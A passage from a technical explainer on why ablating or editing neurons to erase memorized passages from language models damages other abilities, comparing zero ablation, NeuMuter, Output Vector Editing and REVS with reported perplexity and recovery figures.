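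A rise in perplexity is very little evidence of which skills a model has lost, mainly because perplexity is an average and few tokens in ordinary text depend on a calculation or an obscure fact. Suppose one token in 500 does, and the loss on each of those tokens rises by 3, making the right answer about 20 times less probable. The average loss rises by only 0.006, which would take OLMo-2's perplexity from 19.04 to about 19.15. The actual rise of 20% must therefore come mostly from other tokens.

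Perplexity can also stay about the same when a model's ranking of possible next tokens changes, because it depends only on the probabilities of the correct tokens. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten most likely next tokens before and after each edit, on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking. BalancedSubnet scored 0.97 and the curvature edit 0.91, so the curvature edit had changed the model's ordinary predictions more, even though its perplexity was lower.

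When models were pruned for compression in *Compressing LLMs* (2023), perplexity showed no significant change until about 45 to 60% of the weights had been removed. According to the summary of its benchmark results in *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), performance on knowledge-intensive tasks had already suffered at 25 to 30%. With some pruning methods that remove weights in a fixed pattern, models lost over 97% of their accuracy on a test of factual questions while perplexity still looked reasonable.

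Task scores can also hide losses when the test offers a list of answers. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that heavily pruned models often fail to produce an answer they could give before, yet still pick it out of a list. Several of the tests on which the edited OLMo-2 largely kept its score, such as BoolQ, offer a choice of answers, so they may understate the damage. The open-book and closed-book versions of TriviaQA require the same kind of answer, so this problem doesn't explain the difference between them, and the curvature edit damaged the closed-book score over three times as much as the open-book score.

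## Why do broadly active neurons make clean removal hard?

The neurons that localization methods find for a memorized passage also contribute to other text, for which there are three main, compatible explanations. Many of these neurons may be broadly active, meaning they fire on a large share of ordinary text. Neurons that seldom fire may still serve several unrelated features because of superposition. The model may also recite the passage largely with its ordinary knowledge of language, in which case no set of neurons is used only for that passage. A better localization method could avoid broadly active neurons, but it couldn't separate the passage from the language ability the model needs to recite it.

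### What a broadly active neuron costs

Zeroing a neuron changes little or nothing on tokens where its activation is already close to zero. The average rise in loss is therefore roughly

$$\Delta \ell = p \cdot c$$

where *p* is the share of tokens on which the neuron fires and *c* is the average rise in loss on those tokens.

Suppose two neurons contribute equally to reproducing the target passage, and removing either one raises the loss by 0.02 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural) on each token where it would have fired. One fires on 1 in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, so removing it raises the average loss by 0.0000002 and leaves a perplexity of 10 practically unchanged. The other fires on 8 in 10 tokens. Removing it erases no more of the passage but raises the average loss by 0.016, which is 80,000 times as much, and raises perplexity to about 10.16.

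Removing a handful of such neurons could do serious harm. Chang and colleagues measured a 10% rise in perplexity after using Hard Concrete on Pythia-6.9B, which is a rise in loss of about 0.095 nats. Removing six neurons like the second one above would produce the same rise if their effects added up.

Adding up the effects of separate ablations only approximates the effect of doing them together, since neurons can duplicate or counteract each other. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) zeroed three groups of neurons, 20 in total, in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). Zeroing each group separately changed perplexity by +0.2%, +1.3% and −0.3%, for a sum of 1.2%. Zeroing all 20 neurons together raised it by 2.1%.

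Balogh describes seven of the block's 3,072 neurons that fired on between 79.2% and 91.4% of tokens when he ran the model on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. He counted a neuron as firing when its activation was more than 0.1 away from zero. These seven neurons respond to very general properties of text, such as being in the middle of a clause or continuing a list.

### Why localization methods select these neurons

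Most localization scores average over the whole continuation, which favours neurons that are active throughout it. A neuron that fires on 8 tokens in 10 will fire on about 38 of the 48 tokens in a typical continuation, whatever the passage is about. If it adds a vector of length 1 each time, its score under the Activations method is 38/48, or about 0.79. A neuron that fires on one distinctive word and adds a vector of length 10 scores only 10/48, or about 0.21.

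Scores based on the loss have the same bias. If removing the broadly active neuron raises the loss by 0.02 nats on each of 38 tokens, the average loss on the passage rises by 0.016. If removing the specific neuron raises the loss by 0.5 nats on one token, the average rises by only 0.010. The broadly active neuron ranks higher, although the specific neuron would be a far better choice for removal.

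Integrated Gradients is meant to be more selective, because it estimates how much a neuron contributes to the correct token. Balogh applied it to 20 prompts about facts, including capital cities, a planet and a chemical symbol. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt belonged to a group of 27 neurons in the layer that he had already identified as performing general functions. A random selection of 20 would include 0.18 of them on average. Eight of these neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, so they are very unlikely to store the individual facts.

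Zeroing the top 20 neurons for each prompt made the correct answer more likely, by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons push the model towards common words such as "the", so they influence the answer without storing it. This result comes from one layer of a small model and concerns facts. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, which covered nearly all layers, zeroing the neurons found by Integrated Gradients reduced recitation. But a neuron may still score highly because of its general influence on the output.

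Something similar seems to happen with memorized passages. In Chang and colleagues' test on Pythia-6.9B, removing the neurons selected by Hard Concrete raised the loss on ordinary text about 25 times as much as removing random ones. The selected neurons must either fire more often than a typical neuron or have a larger effect when they fire, but this comparison can't show which.

### Frequent firing does not always mean large damage

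Balogh's results also suggest that firing rates don't explain all of the damage. One of his three groups consists of five neurons that usually fire together and promote very common words. Four of them seem to fire on about 90% of all tokens or more. On the tokens where the model seems least sure what kind of word comes next, the group supplies 54% of the size of the block's output. Yet zeroing all five raised perplexity only from 31.79 to 31.86.

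That is about 0.0004 nats per neuron, roughly a fortieth of the figure in the example with the broadly active neuron. Balogh suggests that these neurons add a nearly constant amount that the rest of the residual stream overrides. The effect also varied with how predictable the text was. Removing the group raised perplexity by 2.4% on less predictable text and lowered it by 0.4% on more predictable text.

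A neuron can also matter a lot without being broadly active. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) replaced neurons' activations with their averages, one neuron at a time, and measured the absolute change in loss on 25,088 tokens of web text. Most neurons had an effect close to zero, but a small group had a large effect, particularly on rare tokens. This doesn't establish that the other neurons are dispensable, because a neuron that fires on 1 token in 100,000 would probably not fire at all in a sample this small.

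Firing rate therefore explains only part of the damage. The rest depends on how much the model relies on the neuron, which can also be measured. A localization method can subtract a neuron's importance to ordinary text from its importance to the target text, much as BalancedSubnet does with individual weights.

### Rarely active neurons can serve many features

A neuron that rarely fires may still not be specific to one passage. Suppose a 48-token continuation occurs 100 times in a billion tokens of training data, for a total of 4,800 tokens. A neuron that fires on 1 token in 100,000 fires 10,000 times in the same data. Even if it fired on every token of every copy, more than half of its firings would be on other text.

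Superposition is one reason clean removal is hard. Suppose a neuron helps to produce both a line of a poem and the name of a chemical compound. Its output vector points partly towards each, and when the model recites the poem, other neurons cancel the chemistry part. Zeroing the neuron removes its contribution to both. The loss would barely change perplexity, because such a neuron would fire on only two or three of the roughly 262,000 tokens in Chang and colleagues' test text.

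*Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) gives evidence that most neurons are shared. The researchers looked for neurons that represent a general pattern in a text, such as a tipping point, and neurons that represent its subject area. The vast majority contributed to several patterns or subjects. The set for a single pattern contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model's 1.1 million.

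Even so, silencing such a set had a selective effect. The model could no longer name the pattern in a text, but it still named the subject correctly. It answered both questions correctly when the researchers silenced an equally large random set or the neurons for another pattern. Other functions can apparently still work without some of the neurons they share. But naming a subject is a much easier test than reciting a passage exactly, so ablations that leave broad understanding intact may still damage other memorized passages.

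Checking what a neuron promotes doesn't show that it is specific to the memorized text either. Hakimi and colleagues keep a located neuron only if the token they want to suppress is among the 50 that its output vector promotes or suppresses most. This excludes neurons unrelated to the token, but the token also occurs in many other texts.

It is unclear how much of the damage comes from superposition. If unrelated features shared neurons roughly at random, erasing a mailing address would be about as likely to damage a poem as another address. Chang and colleagues found that the damage in GPT2-XL was concentrated in related passages. This suggests that random sharing isn't the main reason other memorized passages are damaged, although it could still cause many small losses that no one has tested for.

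### Small sets of neurons can control a task

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that single neurons can be useful units for explaining a model's behaviour, which many researchers had doubted because of superposition. The team looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is".

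Researchers tested a set of neurons in two ways. They first replaced the activations of all neurons outside the set with their averages and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. Then they replaced only the activations in the set and checked whether the preference disappeared. The set, about 200 neurons, passed both tests almost perfectly.

Two choices made the sets this small. The researchers measured the neurons' activations instead of the MLP block's combined output, which made the sets about 100 times smaller. They also replaced Integrated Gradients with the newer RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers when it calculates each neuron's influence. RelP gave better results in almost every setting and needed one backward pass instead of ten. Since Chang and colleagues used Integrated Gradients in one of their methods, some of the imprecision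 in their results may come from the scoring rather than from how the model stores text.

However, a small set of neurons may also do other things, and the two tests measure only its role in subject-verb agreement. Such agreement is part of nearly all English text, so nobody would expect to remove it without collateral damage. It also requires only a choice between two verb forms, while reciting a 48-token continuation requires 48 correct choices from the whole vocabulary. Arora and colleagues' result weakens the claim that superposition makes neurons hopeless as targets, but it doesn't show that a memorized passage has its own small set of neurons.

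### How much of a recited passage is actually memorized?

A model that can predict part of a passage from its opening may not need a separate memory of that part. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) tried to separate such cases from recall. They studied training sequences for which Pythia models, given 32 tokens, reproduce the next 32 exactly. They call a sequence "guessed" if about half or more of the continuation can be predicted from the opening, for example because it repeats earlier phrases, and "recalled" otherwise.

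They then trained small image-recognition networks to sort sequences into guessed, recalled and non-memorized using only the model's attention patterns, which should differ between categories if the categories reflect different mechanisms. The worst-recognized category scored 89.0% out of 100%. An earlier four-category classification, based partly on how often a text occurred in training, scored 64.7%. Having fewer categories makes the task easier, but the best three-way division still beat the best four-way one after an adjustment for chance, by 83.6% to 63.7%.

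Dentan and colleagues conclude that a significant proportion of the text extractable from these models is guessed. Their evidence that guessing uses a separate mechanism is somewhat circular, because repetitive text will produce distinctive attention patterns whether or not the model has memorized it. They also looked only at attention and didn't remove anything from the model. Still, by their definition of guessing, erasing a guessed passage completely would mean damaging the model's ability to continue repetitions and templates.

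In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts found many similar cases among memorized text that seemed rare in Pythia's training data. They inspected the 6% of memorized sequences that occurred less than once in five million training examples. Of these, 54% followed templates whose variable parts were usually already in the prompt. Another 21% were variants of other text with different spacing, punctuation or wording, 17% followed a pattern such as counting, and 8% combined several common patterns. In some cases, a version of the model saved before it was trained on the sequence could already produce it.

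### Triggers spread over several tokens

Guessing alone can't explain most recited passages. To find out what the memorized part depends on, Huang and colleagues continued training Pythia models on their original data with 100 new passages inserted, and compared them with otherwise identical models trained without the passages. They also inserted versions of the passages with shuffled tokens.

Researchers gave a trained model the opening of a memorized passage and replaced the model's internal state at one token and one layer with the state from unrelated text. If the next memorized token changed, that token depended on the state they had replaced. If the token stayed the same no matter which state they replaced, the model didn't need any single part of the opening to produce it.

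Only some of the memorized tokens depended on the opening in this way, and the share fell as the recitation went on. Others depended on nearby grammar. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening bracket, and an object depended on its verb. No single state contained the whole passage. The memorized tokens that did depend on the opening usually depended on states in the middle layers, which represent more abstract features than individual words.

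The twin models allowed a more direct test of whether recitation uses ordinary language processing. The researchers copied internal states from the model that had memorized a passage into its twin. For a given MLP block, they compared how often the twin then produced the memorized token under three conditions: without copying anything into or out of the block (*p*_none), when they copied the block's input (*p*_in), and when they copied its output (*p*_out). With a copied input, the twin has to process it with weights that have never encountered the passage. The share of the block's effect that these weights could reproduce is

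$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

If the three rates were 10%, 40% and 60%, *R* would be 30/50, or 60%.

In most layers of the 160-million-parameter model, *R* was above 50% for both MLP and attention blocks. A few blocks in the lower layers scored only about 30%, so they probably store some information specific to the passages. These figures cover only tokens that the twin couldn't predict by itself, and they apply to one token at a time. Copying states sometimes made the twin produce one or two memorized tokens in a row, but almost never four.

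Two other results fit the idea that models use their language ability to memorize text. Models generally memorized natural passages better than shuffled ones. Soon after seeing a passage once, Pythia-6.9B could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of a natural passage and about 5 of a shuffled one. This reliance on language ability may make memorized passages harder to remove without collateral damage.

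If many different inputs can lead to the same abstract state, blocking one prompt won't remove the memorized text. Huang and colleagues pruned neurons in GPT-Neo 125M until the model reproduced only about 4 tokens of a passage when prompted with its original opening. Prompting from another position in the passage yielded up to 14 tokens on average, and replacing words in the prompt with similar ones yielded up to 11. Some increase is likely by chance, because these are the best results from many prompts. The pruned model also often produced repetitive text for the altered prompts, so the ablation had caused damage without fully removing the passage.

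### A shared mechanism for starting to recite

A model might store passages in a widely distributed form but start reciting them with a much smaller mechanism. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for such a mechanism in GPT-Neo 125M. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model recited exactly, then shortened each opening until a single token determined whether the model recited the passage or wrote something else. This let them compare the model's processing in the two cases at that point.

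They searched for the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered at this point. A set of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, was important for starting a recitation. Disrupting these connections with signals from contrasting sentences also interfered with recitations already under way, lowering accuracy on memorized tokens from 97% to 12%. Another set of only 14 connections was important for continuing a recitation but explained poorly how one starts.

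Both sets also affected other kinds of text. Disrupting the larger set lowered accuracy on memorized tokens from 77.6% to 9.3% for computer code and from 90.5% to 5.2% for web pages. The mechanism seems to serve many passages, like the attention head that Eichin and colleagues found, so disabling it would erase more than one.

The result doesn't show that switching these connections off would work. When Lasy and colleagues set the signals to zero or to an average, the sets of connections no longer explained the model's behaviour well. The disruption depended on carefully matched sentences, many from short, formulaic biographies of athletes. They suggest that memorization may combine a compact trigger with more distributed storage. Their results are consistent with this, but they tested only the trigger.

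### Ordinary stories and random strings

Ghosal and colleagues found that erasing memorized children's stories damaged a model more than erasing random-token canaries. This is the most direct evidence that natural text is harder to remove. They used two of Chang and colleagues' methods, Hard Concrete and Integrated Gradients, on a 24-layer model with about 344 million parameters.

The researchers measured forgetting by the rise in loss on the repeated texts, and damage by the rise in loss on new stories. The measure of forgetting makes canaries look easier to erase than they are. Once a model has forgotten a random string, it can do little better than guess, so the loss can rise very far. The model can still predict a forgotten story fairly well because the story is simple and in plain English, so the loss has less room to rise. But this can't explain why removing ordinary stories did more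 damage, since they measured damage on new stories in both cases.

The losses on repeated and new stories fell at the same time during training. By contrast, other researchers had found that memorization of wrongly labelled examples occurred in a separate phase. Eichin and colleagues observed a similar overlap in Pythia-1B. Less than a tenth of the way through training, the model predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorized sequences, at about the same time as its score on a basic grammar test stopped rising quickly. Learning two things at the same time makes it more plausible that they share neurons, but doesn't prove it.

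The repeated stories also made up about 39% of all the stories the model was trained on, an unusually large share. The model may have learned much of its English from them, which would tie them more closely to its general ability than a passage in a large, varied dataset would be. The comparison with canaries is still fair because the canaries were repeated as often as the stories, but the size of the effect may differ in large models.

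### Why training might prefer shared features

Ghosal and colleagues also prove a theorem that suggests why training would mix memorized text with general ability. The theorem applies to a much simpler network than a language model, with two layers and no nonlinear steps, so the whole network just multiplies its input by a matrix *W*. The network learns from a set of ordinary examples and one repeated example. Each input has a general part, containing features useful for many examples, and a part that identifies the individual example.

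The identifying part of the repeated example is perpendicular to that of every other example, so the network could store the repeated example in that direction alone. Erasing it later would then affect nothing else. But according to the theorem, training doesn't reach this solution.

This happens because this kind of training ends at the smallest matrix that fits the data, with size measured by the sum of the squared entries. A large change in one direction adds a lot to this sum. One change of size 1 adds 1, but ten perpendicular changes of size 0.1 add only 10 × 0.01, or 0.1.

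Let *W*\* be the smallest matrix that fits the ordinary examples, and let Δ be the change in output needed to memorize the repeated one. Storing the example separately gives a matrix of size

$$\|W_{\text{separate}}\|^2 = \|W^*\|^2 + \|\Delta\|^2$$

Suppose instead that the network spreads the change over the *r* general directions that *W*\* already uses, plus one new direction. Then

$$\|W_{\text{shared}}\|^2 \le \|W^*\|^2 + \frac{2\|\Delta\|^2}{r}$$

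When *r* is 10, sharing adds at most a fifth as much as separate storage. The separate solution is therefore not the smallest, so training will end at a different one.

The proof requires training with squared error and infinitely small steps, starting from particular initial weights. The general features must be enough to fit the ordinary examples perfectly, and *W*\* must use more than two directions, all of them weakly. The change Δ must have a length greater than 1 and be perpendicular to every output that *W*\* can produce. The proof also relies on a shared solution being able to fit all the examples at once, which isn't always possible because the ordinary examples may already determine exactly how the network has to use its general features.

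Even where its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out only complete separation, so training could still reach a solution that stores most of the example separately. The theorem is a plausible explanation for the results with stories, but it can't predict how much damage an ablation would cause in a transformer.

### Evidence that memorized text is partly separate

Some experiments have found a clearer division between memorized text and general ability. Stoehr and colleagues changed one token at a time in the 50-token openings of memorized paragraphs. Replacing a distinctive word could shorten the exact recitation by up to 45 of 50 tokens. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation began, had this effect.

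After such a change, the model usually wrote a different continuation that was still sensible and grammatical. Since it could still write that kind of text without reproducing the exact wording, recitation must depend on something beyond general language ability. On average, though, recitations survived these changes better than continuations of other text did.

The paragraphs also had a recognizable location in the model. Fine-tuning the most sensitive 0.1% of weights, many of them in the lower layers, erased them, while fine-tuning a random 0.1% didn't work at all. The objective used to choose the sensitive weights also penalized changes to other text.

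Dentan and colleagues suspect that this location is typical mainly of guessed text. They found that 54% of the samples in the dataset were computer code, which is easier to predict because of its strict syntax. In their own analysis, guessed text was associated with attention in the lower layers, and recalled text with attention to the immediately preceding tokens in the upper layers.

However, code can't be the whole explanation, because Eichin and colleagues excluded code and repetitive sequences and still found that memorized text depended most on the lower layers. Dentan and colleagues looked for attention patterns that distinguish types of text, while Eichin and colleagues measured how the loss responds to changes in the weights, which is more relevant to removal. They confirmed it by zeroing a tiny number of weights, which stopped nearly all recitation in their sample with little effect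 on other text.

This is the strongest evidence that reciting natural prose can be separated from ordinary language ability. However, it concerns recitation in general, not the removal of a single passage.

Eichin and colleagues' analysis of training also suggests that some memorized passages may be easier to separate than others. When a passage occurred more than five times in the training data, learning from other text tended to undo the memorization, so the model needed further copies to restore it. These passages evidently depend on weights that other text also changes. When a passage occurred five times or fewer, learning from other text had almost no effect on average, so removing it might cause less damage. However, the sample contained only 32 passages in each group, and the researchers didn't compare the damage from removing each group.

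### Which texts each explanation covers

Broadly active neurons can interfere with the removal of any text. A localization method that uses only the target text will select these neurons whether the target is a password or a poem, because they fire on many tokens in both. Superposition could also affect any text, since even a random string has to share neurons with something else if the model stores more features than it has neurons. Canaries can be removed fairly cleanly, which suggests that neither problem is severe when the target has little in common with other text.

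A model relies on its language ability when it reproduces memorized text that it can partly predict. This reliance matters most for templates, code and repetitive text, where much of the continuation follows from the opening. It matters less for stories, articles and poems, and least for passwords, identification numbers and other random strings.

Many passages mix predictable text with text that is hard to guess. In a mailing address, the format is predictable, but the house number and postcode are mostly arbitrary. Only the arbitrary parts need to be removed for privacy. An ablation that also disables the format will impair the model's ability to write other addresses without adding any privacy. In a poem or an article, the hard-to-guess words are scattered among words the model could predict anyway. Removing the model's memory of the hard-to-guess words would stop exact recitation, but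 the model might still reproduce much of the original wording.

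## Can the damage be reduced by gentler edits or different training?

Zero ablation removes a neuron's whole contribution on every input, so it also harms the model's predictions on any ordinary text that activates the neuron as strongly as the target passage does. After training, a developer could instead reduce the neuron's activation or change what it adds to the residual stream. A developer could also train the model from the start to store memorized text in neurons that the rest of the model doesn't depend on.

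### Turning neurons down

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, introduced NeuMuter, which scales neurons instead of switching them off. Each neuron gets a mask value *m_i* between 0 and 1, and the output of an MLP block becomes

$$\sum_i m_i\,a_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

A value of 0 is the same as zero ablation, and a value of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged.

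Scaling by itself doesn't make an edit more selective. If a neuron has an activation of 4.0 on the target passage and 3.8 on a weather report, a mask value of 0.5 halves its contribution to both. The report suffers less, but less of the passage disappears too. Any advantage has to come from choosing which neurons to turn down and by how much. NeuMuter learns this by adjusting the mask, but not the model's weights, to reduce

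$$L = -\ell_{\text{target}} + \lambda\,D_{\text{neighbours}} + \eta\,S$$

The first term rewards raising the loss on the target passages. *D* measures how far the mask shifts the model's predictions on similar texts, and *S* penalizes suppressing many neurons.

NeuMuter's approach is close to the reverse of the mask methods that Chang and colleagues tested, which look for neurons that are sufficient to produce a passage. Those methods can miss a substitute neuron that takes over after the ablation. NeuMuter is less likely to miss one, because the loss on the passage doesn't rise until the mask has turned down the substitutes too.

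BERT generates the similar texts, or neighbours, by replacing the tokens of a target passage one after another with its own predictions. Each neighbour has similar grammar to the target but different content. Neurons that handle grammar and common phrases matter to both texts, so the second term penalizes masks that suppress them. A neighbour of a mailing address would probably still look like an address, so this might protect the format while still allowing the house number to be removed. Because BERT generates the neighbours, the developer doesn't need the original training data. But the neighbours have to differ enough from the target. When BERT replaced only 1% of the tokens, average task accuracy after the edit was about 1% lower than when it replaced all of them.

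After training, NeuMuter keeps the mask values of about 1% of the neurons as permanent scaling factors and leaves the rest unchanged. Hou and colleagues tested it on three GPT-Neo models with 32 memorized passages of 200 tokens each. They ran every method until the passages scored no higher than unseen text on both teacher-forced accuracy and the overlap between each passage and the model's output when prompted from different positions in that passage. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, NeuMuter brought teacher-forced accuracy down to 31%.

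The table compares perplexity after NeuMuter with perplexity after zeroing neurons found by Integrated Gradients, averaged over text from the Pile and Wikipedia.

| Model | Integrated Gradients, zeroed | NeuMuter |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 200.85 | 39.17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 246.38 | 17.92 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 341.15 | 16.52 |

NeuMuter lowered average accuracy on nine tasks by only 0.42% in the smallest model and 0.1% in the largest. When it targeted 256 passages instead of 32, accuracy in the 1.3B model fell by about 1%.

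Requiring equal erasure makes this comparison fairer than most, but it doesn't isolate the effect of scaling, since the two methods also choose different neurons and only NeuMuter protects other text. Zeroing the neurons NeuMuter chose would have isolated that effect, but Hou and colleagues don't report such a run. Sakarvadia and colleagues still zeroed weights but sharply reduced the damage from a weight mask by adding a loss term for other text, so NeuMuter's protection of other text may well explain more of its success than the scaling does.

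Most of the erasure in the 1.3B model came from the later layers. Scaling neurons in the first ten blocks lowered teacher-forced accuracy by about 2%, compared with 55% for neurons in later blocks. Restricting the mask to eight important blocks worked as well as applying it to every block, so a developer could leave many early neurons untouched.

After the edit, the loss on 19 of the 32 passages was within 0.5 of the average on comparison texts, but on four it differed by more than 1.0, so not every target looked like new text. In the GPT-Neo experiments, Hou and colleagues didn't test whether other memorized passages survived, although Chang and colleagues had found the worst collateral damage there. Their test on the TOFU benchmark came closer to this. They used models fine-tuned on question-and-answer biographies of 200 fictional authors and erased 1%, 5% or 10% of them. In Llama 2 7B,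 a score that combined questions about the remaining fictional authors, real authors and general facts stayed close to its original level. NeuMuter seems to preserve general ability and much of the related material, but a combined score can't show whether erasing one address or poem would leave the exact wording of another intact.

### Rewriting what a neuron adds

Hakimi and colleagues' method, Output Vector Editing, rewrites a neuron's output vector without changing its activation. The new vector is meant to oppose one token of the target passage while keeping the neuron's effect on all other tokens the same.

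At the end of a transformer, the unembedding matrix *U* turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token *w* has its own column **u**_w, and the inner product **u**_w · **v** measures how much an output vector **v** directly raises that token's score. To suppress token *t*, one would like to shift its score by some amount δ and every other score by zero. Usually no change to the vector does this exactly, because an output vector in OLMo-7B has only 4,096 numbers with which to control more than 50,000 scores. The method therefore takes the change with the smallest total squared error:

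$$\Delta\mathbf{v} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{z}} \left\| U^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{z} - \delta\,\mathbf{e}_t \right\|^2 = \delta\,(UU^{\mathsf T})^{-1}\mathbf{u}_t$$

Here **e**_t is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place of token *t*. The token's score shifts by only a fraction of δ, which is

$$c_t = \mathbf{u}_t^{\mathsf T}(UU^{\mathsf T})^{-1}\mathbf{u}_t$$

The fractions for all tokens add up to 4,096, the number of dimensions, so they average about 8%. Part of the change also affects other tokens' scores.

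To compensate, Hakimi and colleagues request a contribution of the opposite sign and 20 times the size. If a neuron originally adds *s* to the token's score, it adds *s*(1 − 21*c_t*) after the edit. If *s* is 2.0 and *c_t* is 0.2, the new contribution is −6.4, so the neuron now counteracts others that still promote the token. Zero ablation could only reduce the contribution to zero. But if *c_t* is only 0.02, the neuron still adds 1.16, so the edit is weaker than zero ablation.

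The results fit this calculation. When the researchers edited each passage at one position, all 28 passages with a typical *c_t* below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of those with a typical *c_t* of at least 0.20.

The choice of position also affects collateral damage. Rare tokens tend to have a low *c_t*, so the method works better on common ones. But more of the model's other text depends on common tokens. Hakimi and colleagues compared rules for choosing the position, with at most five output-vector updates per passage. Editing at the rarest token left 81% of passages recoverable. In other texts, it made wrong 0.9% of the correct predictions where the edited or similarly targeted tokens came next. Editing where they expected the strongest suppression left 50% of passages recoverable and made 10.7% of those predictions wrong.

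Their main version spreads the updates over several positions. It picks the position with the most predicted suppression relative to the size of the weight change, edits the neurons there, then rescores the remaining positions on the edited model. It stops after a fixed number of updates, either five or twenty.

*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) is the closest rival method. It also translates an output vector into token scores, but it lowers the target token's score step by step until the token drops to a chosen rank, then converts the scores back into a vector. It makes many smaller changes across more layers, with about 376 updates per passage in OLMo-7B.

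### Less recitation, more damage to particular words

The table gives results for the 634 memorized passages in OLMo-7B, edited one at a time. A passage counts as recovered if the model reproduces its 20-token continuation at least approximately in any of 21 outputs. The next column gives the share of correct predictions the model lost in other texts where a targeted token was the correct next token.

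| Intervention | Updates per passage | Passages recovered | Same-token predictions lost | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zeroing, one position | 2.8 | 86.91% | 1.66% | 0.06% |
| Zeroing, neurons from the five-update edit | 5.0 | 71.92% | 4.65% | 0.33% |
| Rewriting random neurons | 5.0 | 100% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Output Vector Editing, five updates | 5.0 | 24.45% | 19.31% | 0.12% |
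| Output Vector Editing, twenty updates | 19.4 | 2.05% | 53.34% | 0.51% |
| REVS | 376.0 | 32.02% | 4.06% | 0.20% |

Rewriting random neurons left every passage recoverable, so the choice of neurons matters. Rewriting the selected neurons left only a third as many passages recoverable as zeroing them did, and it did less harm to ordinary text, but it spoiled four times as many same-token predictions. Rewriting therefore moves the damage from text in general to text that needs the suppressed words.

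With twenty updates, the model lost more than half of these predictions to remove one 20-token continuation, though perplexity rose by only about 0.5%. Hakimi and colleagues illustrate the damage with a severe case in which a five-update edit stopped the model from completing the name of the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The probability of "de" after "Mishcon" fell from about 93% to practically zero.

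The test sampled contexts in which the original model was especially confident, so most of these losses weren't borderline cases. However, the test somewhat favours REVS. It covered tokens targeted by any of the compared methods, and REVS targeted only one token per passage, so some of the tested tokens were ones REVS hadn't targeted.

REVS looked slightly better than the five-update edit under greedy decoding, with 12.6% of passages still reproduced compared with 14.5%. The order reversed when the researchers added random sampling and beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once. When they then increased the number of outputs from 21 to 76 on a subset of 100 passages, recovery rose from 28% to 42% for REVS and from 25% to 29% for the five-update edit. The twenty-update edit remained the most effective, with recovery rising from 1% to 2%.

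An edit can also lower the recovery rate by breaking the model. Hakimi and colleagues tried making the end-of-text token more likely instead of directly suppressing the memorized passage. Only 18% of the passages remained recoverable, but the model stopped early in 90% of its greedy outputs, so a user who wanted an ordinary continuation of the same opening would often have received a fragment.

Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and correct the residual stream as the model generates text. Hakimi and colleagues subtracted a fixed direction at every position, which left 28% of passages recoverable but raised perplexity by 6%. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) applies a correction only where a probe of the model's activations exceeds a threshold, and in several of its tests this preserved performance better than rival methods. Neither approach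 protects a model whose weights are public, since anyone running it can leave out the correction.

### Other memorized text can still disappear

Unlike Hakimi and colleagues, Ashuach and colleagues checked text that they wanted the model to keep. They used email addresses and web addresses that Llama-3-8B had memorized in ordinary training. They erased 50 at a time with REVS, targeting the two rarest tokens in each, and tested the model on the remaining addresses.

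Erasing 50 email addresses left the model able to recite about 66% of the others, while erasing 50 web addresses left it able to recite only 31% of the others. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test stayed at about 62% in both cases, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the loss of addresses the model was supposed to keep.

The researchers planted social security numbers in the model by fine-tuning, and it kept 82% of the ones they didn't target. These numbers are closer to random strings, which other experiments have also found easier to separate, though planting them by fine-tuning may have made a difference too. Chang and colleagues found that zero ablation did the most damage to closely related passages, and rewriting output vectors still doesn't remove that problem.

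### What happens when edits accumulate

For most of the OLMo-7B figures, the researchers restored the model after every passage. A developer who receives removal requests over time can't do that without bringing back the earlier passages. Hakimi and colleagues therefore applied 100 edits in succession, and repeated the experiment with the same passages in three different orders. Perplexity was 16.59 before the first edit.

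| Method | Average rise after 50 edits | Average rise after 100 edits | Range after 100 edits | Recovered after 100 edits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Output Vector Editing, five updates | 1.30 | 52.88 | 1.51 to 107.65 | 3.7% |
| Output Vector Editing, twenty updates | 3.21 | 255.17 | 8.14 to 747.42 | 0.3% |
| REVS | 0.98 | 2.10 | 1.24 to 2.60 | 26.0% |

With five updates per passage, the model was still usable after 50 edits. After 100, its perplexity had more than quadrupled on average, and its accuracy on the HellaSwag test had fallen by 15 points. The damage depended heavily on the order of the edits. In the mildest run, perplexity rose by only 1.51, though HellaSwag accuracy still fell by 4.5 points.

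A few large updates can change a model's output vectors more than many small ones. At five updates per passage, 100 passages require about 500 updates, which affect only a tiny share of the vectors. After those 100 passages, the vectors' total distance from their original values was 13.8 for the five-update edit and 3.3 for REVS, which made about 75 times as many updates.

Rewriting a neuron can also make its contribution much larger than before, on every input that activates it, whereas zeroing can remove no more than the neuron was already contributing. This may be why the damage sometimes grew so suddenly, but Hakimi and colleagues didn't run the same sequence with zero ablation, so it isn't certain that zeroing would have been safer.

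Few passages could be recovered after 100 edits, partly because of this general damage. In the mildest run, 9% were still recoverable, compared with 1% in each of the two runs where perplexity rose sharply.

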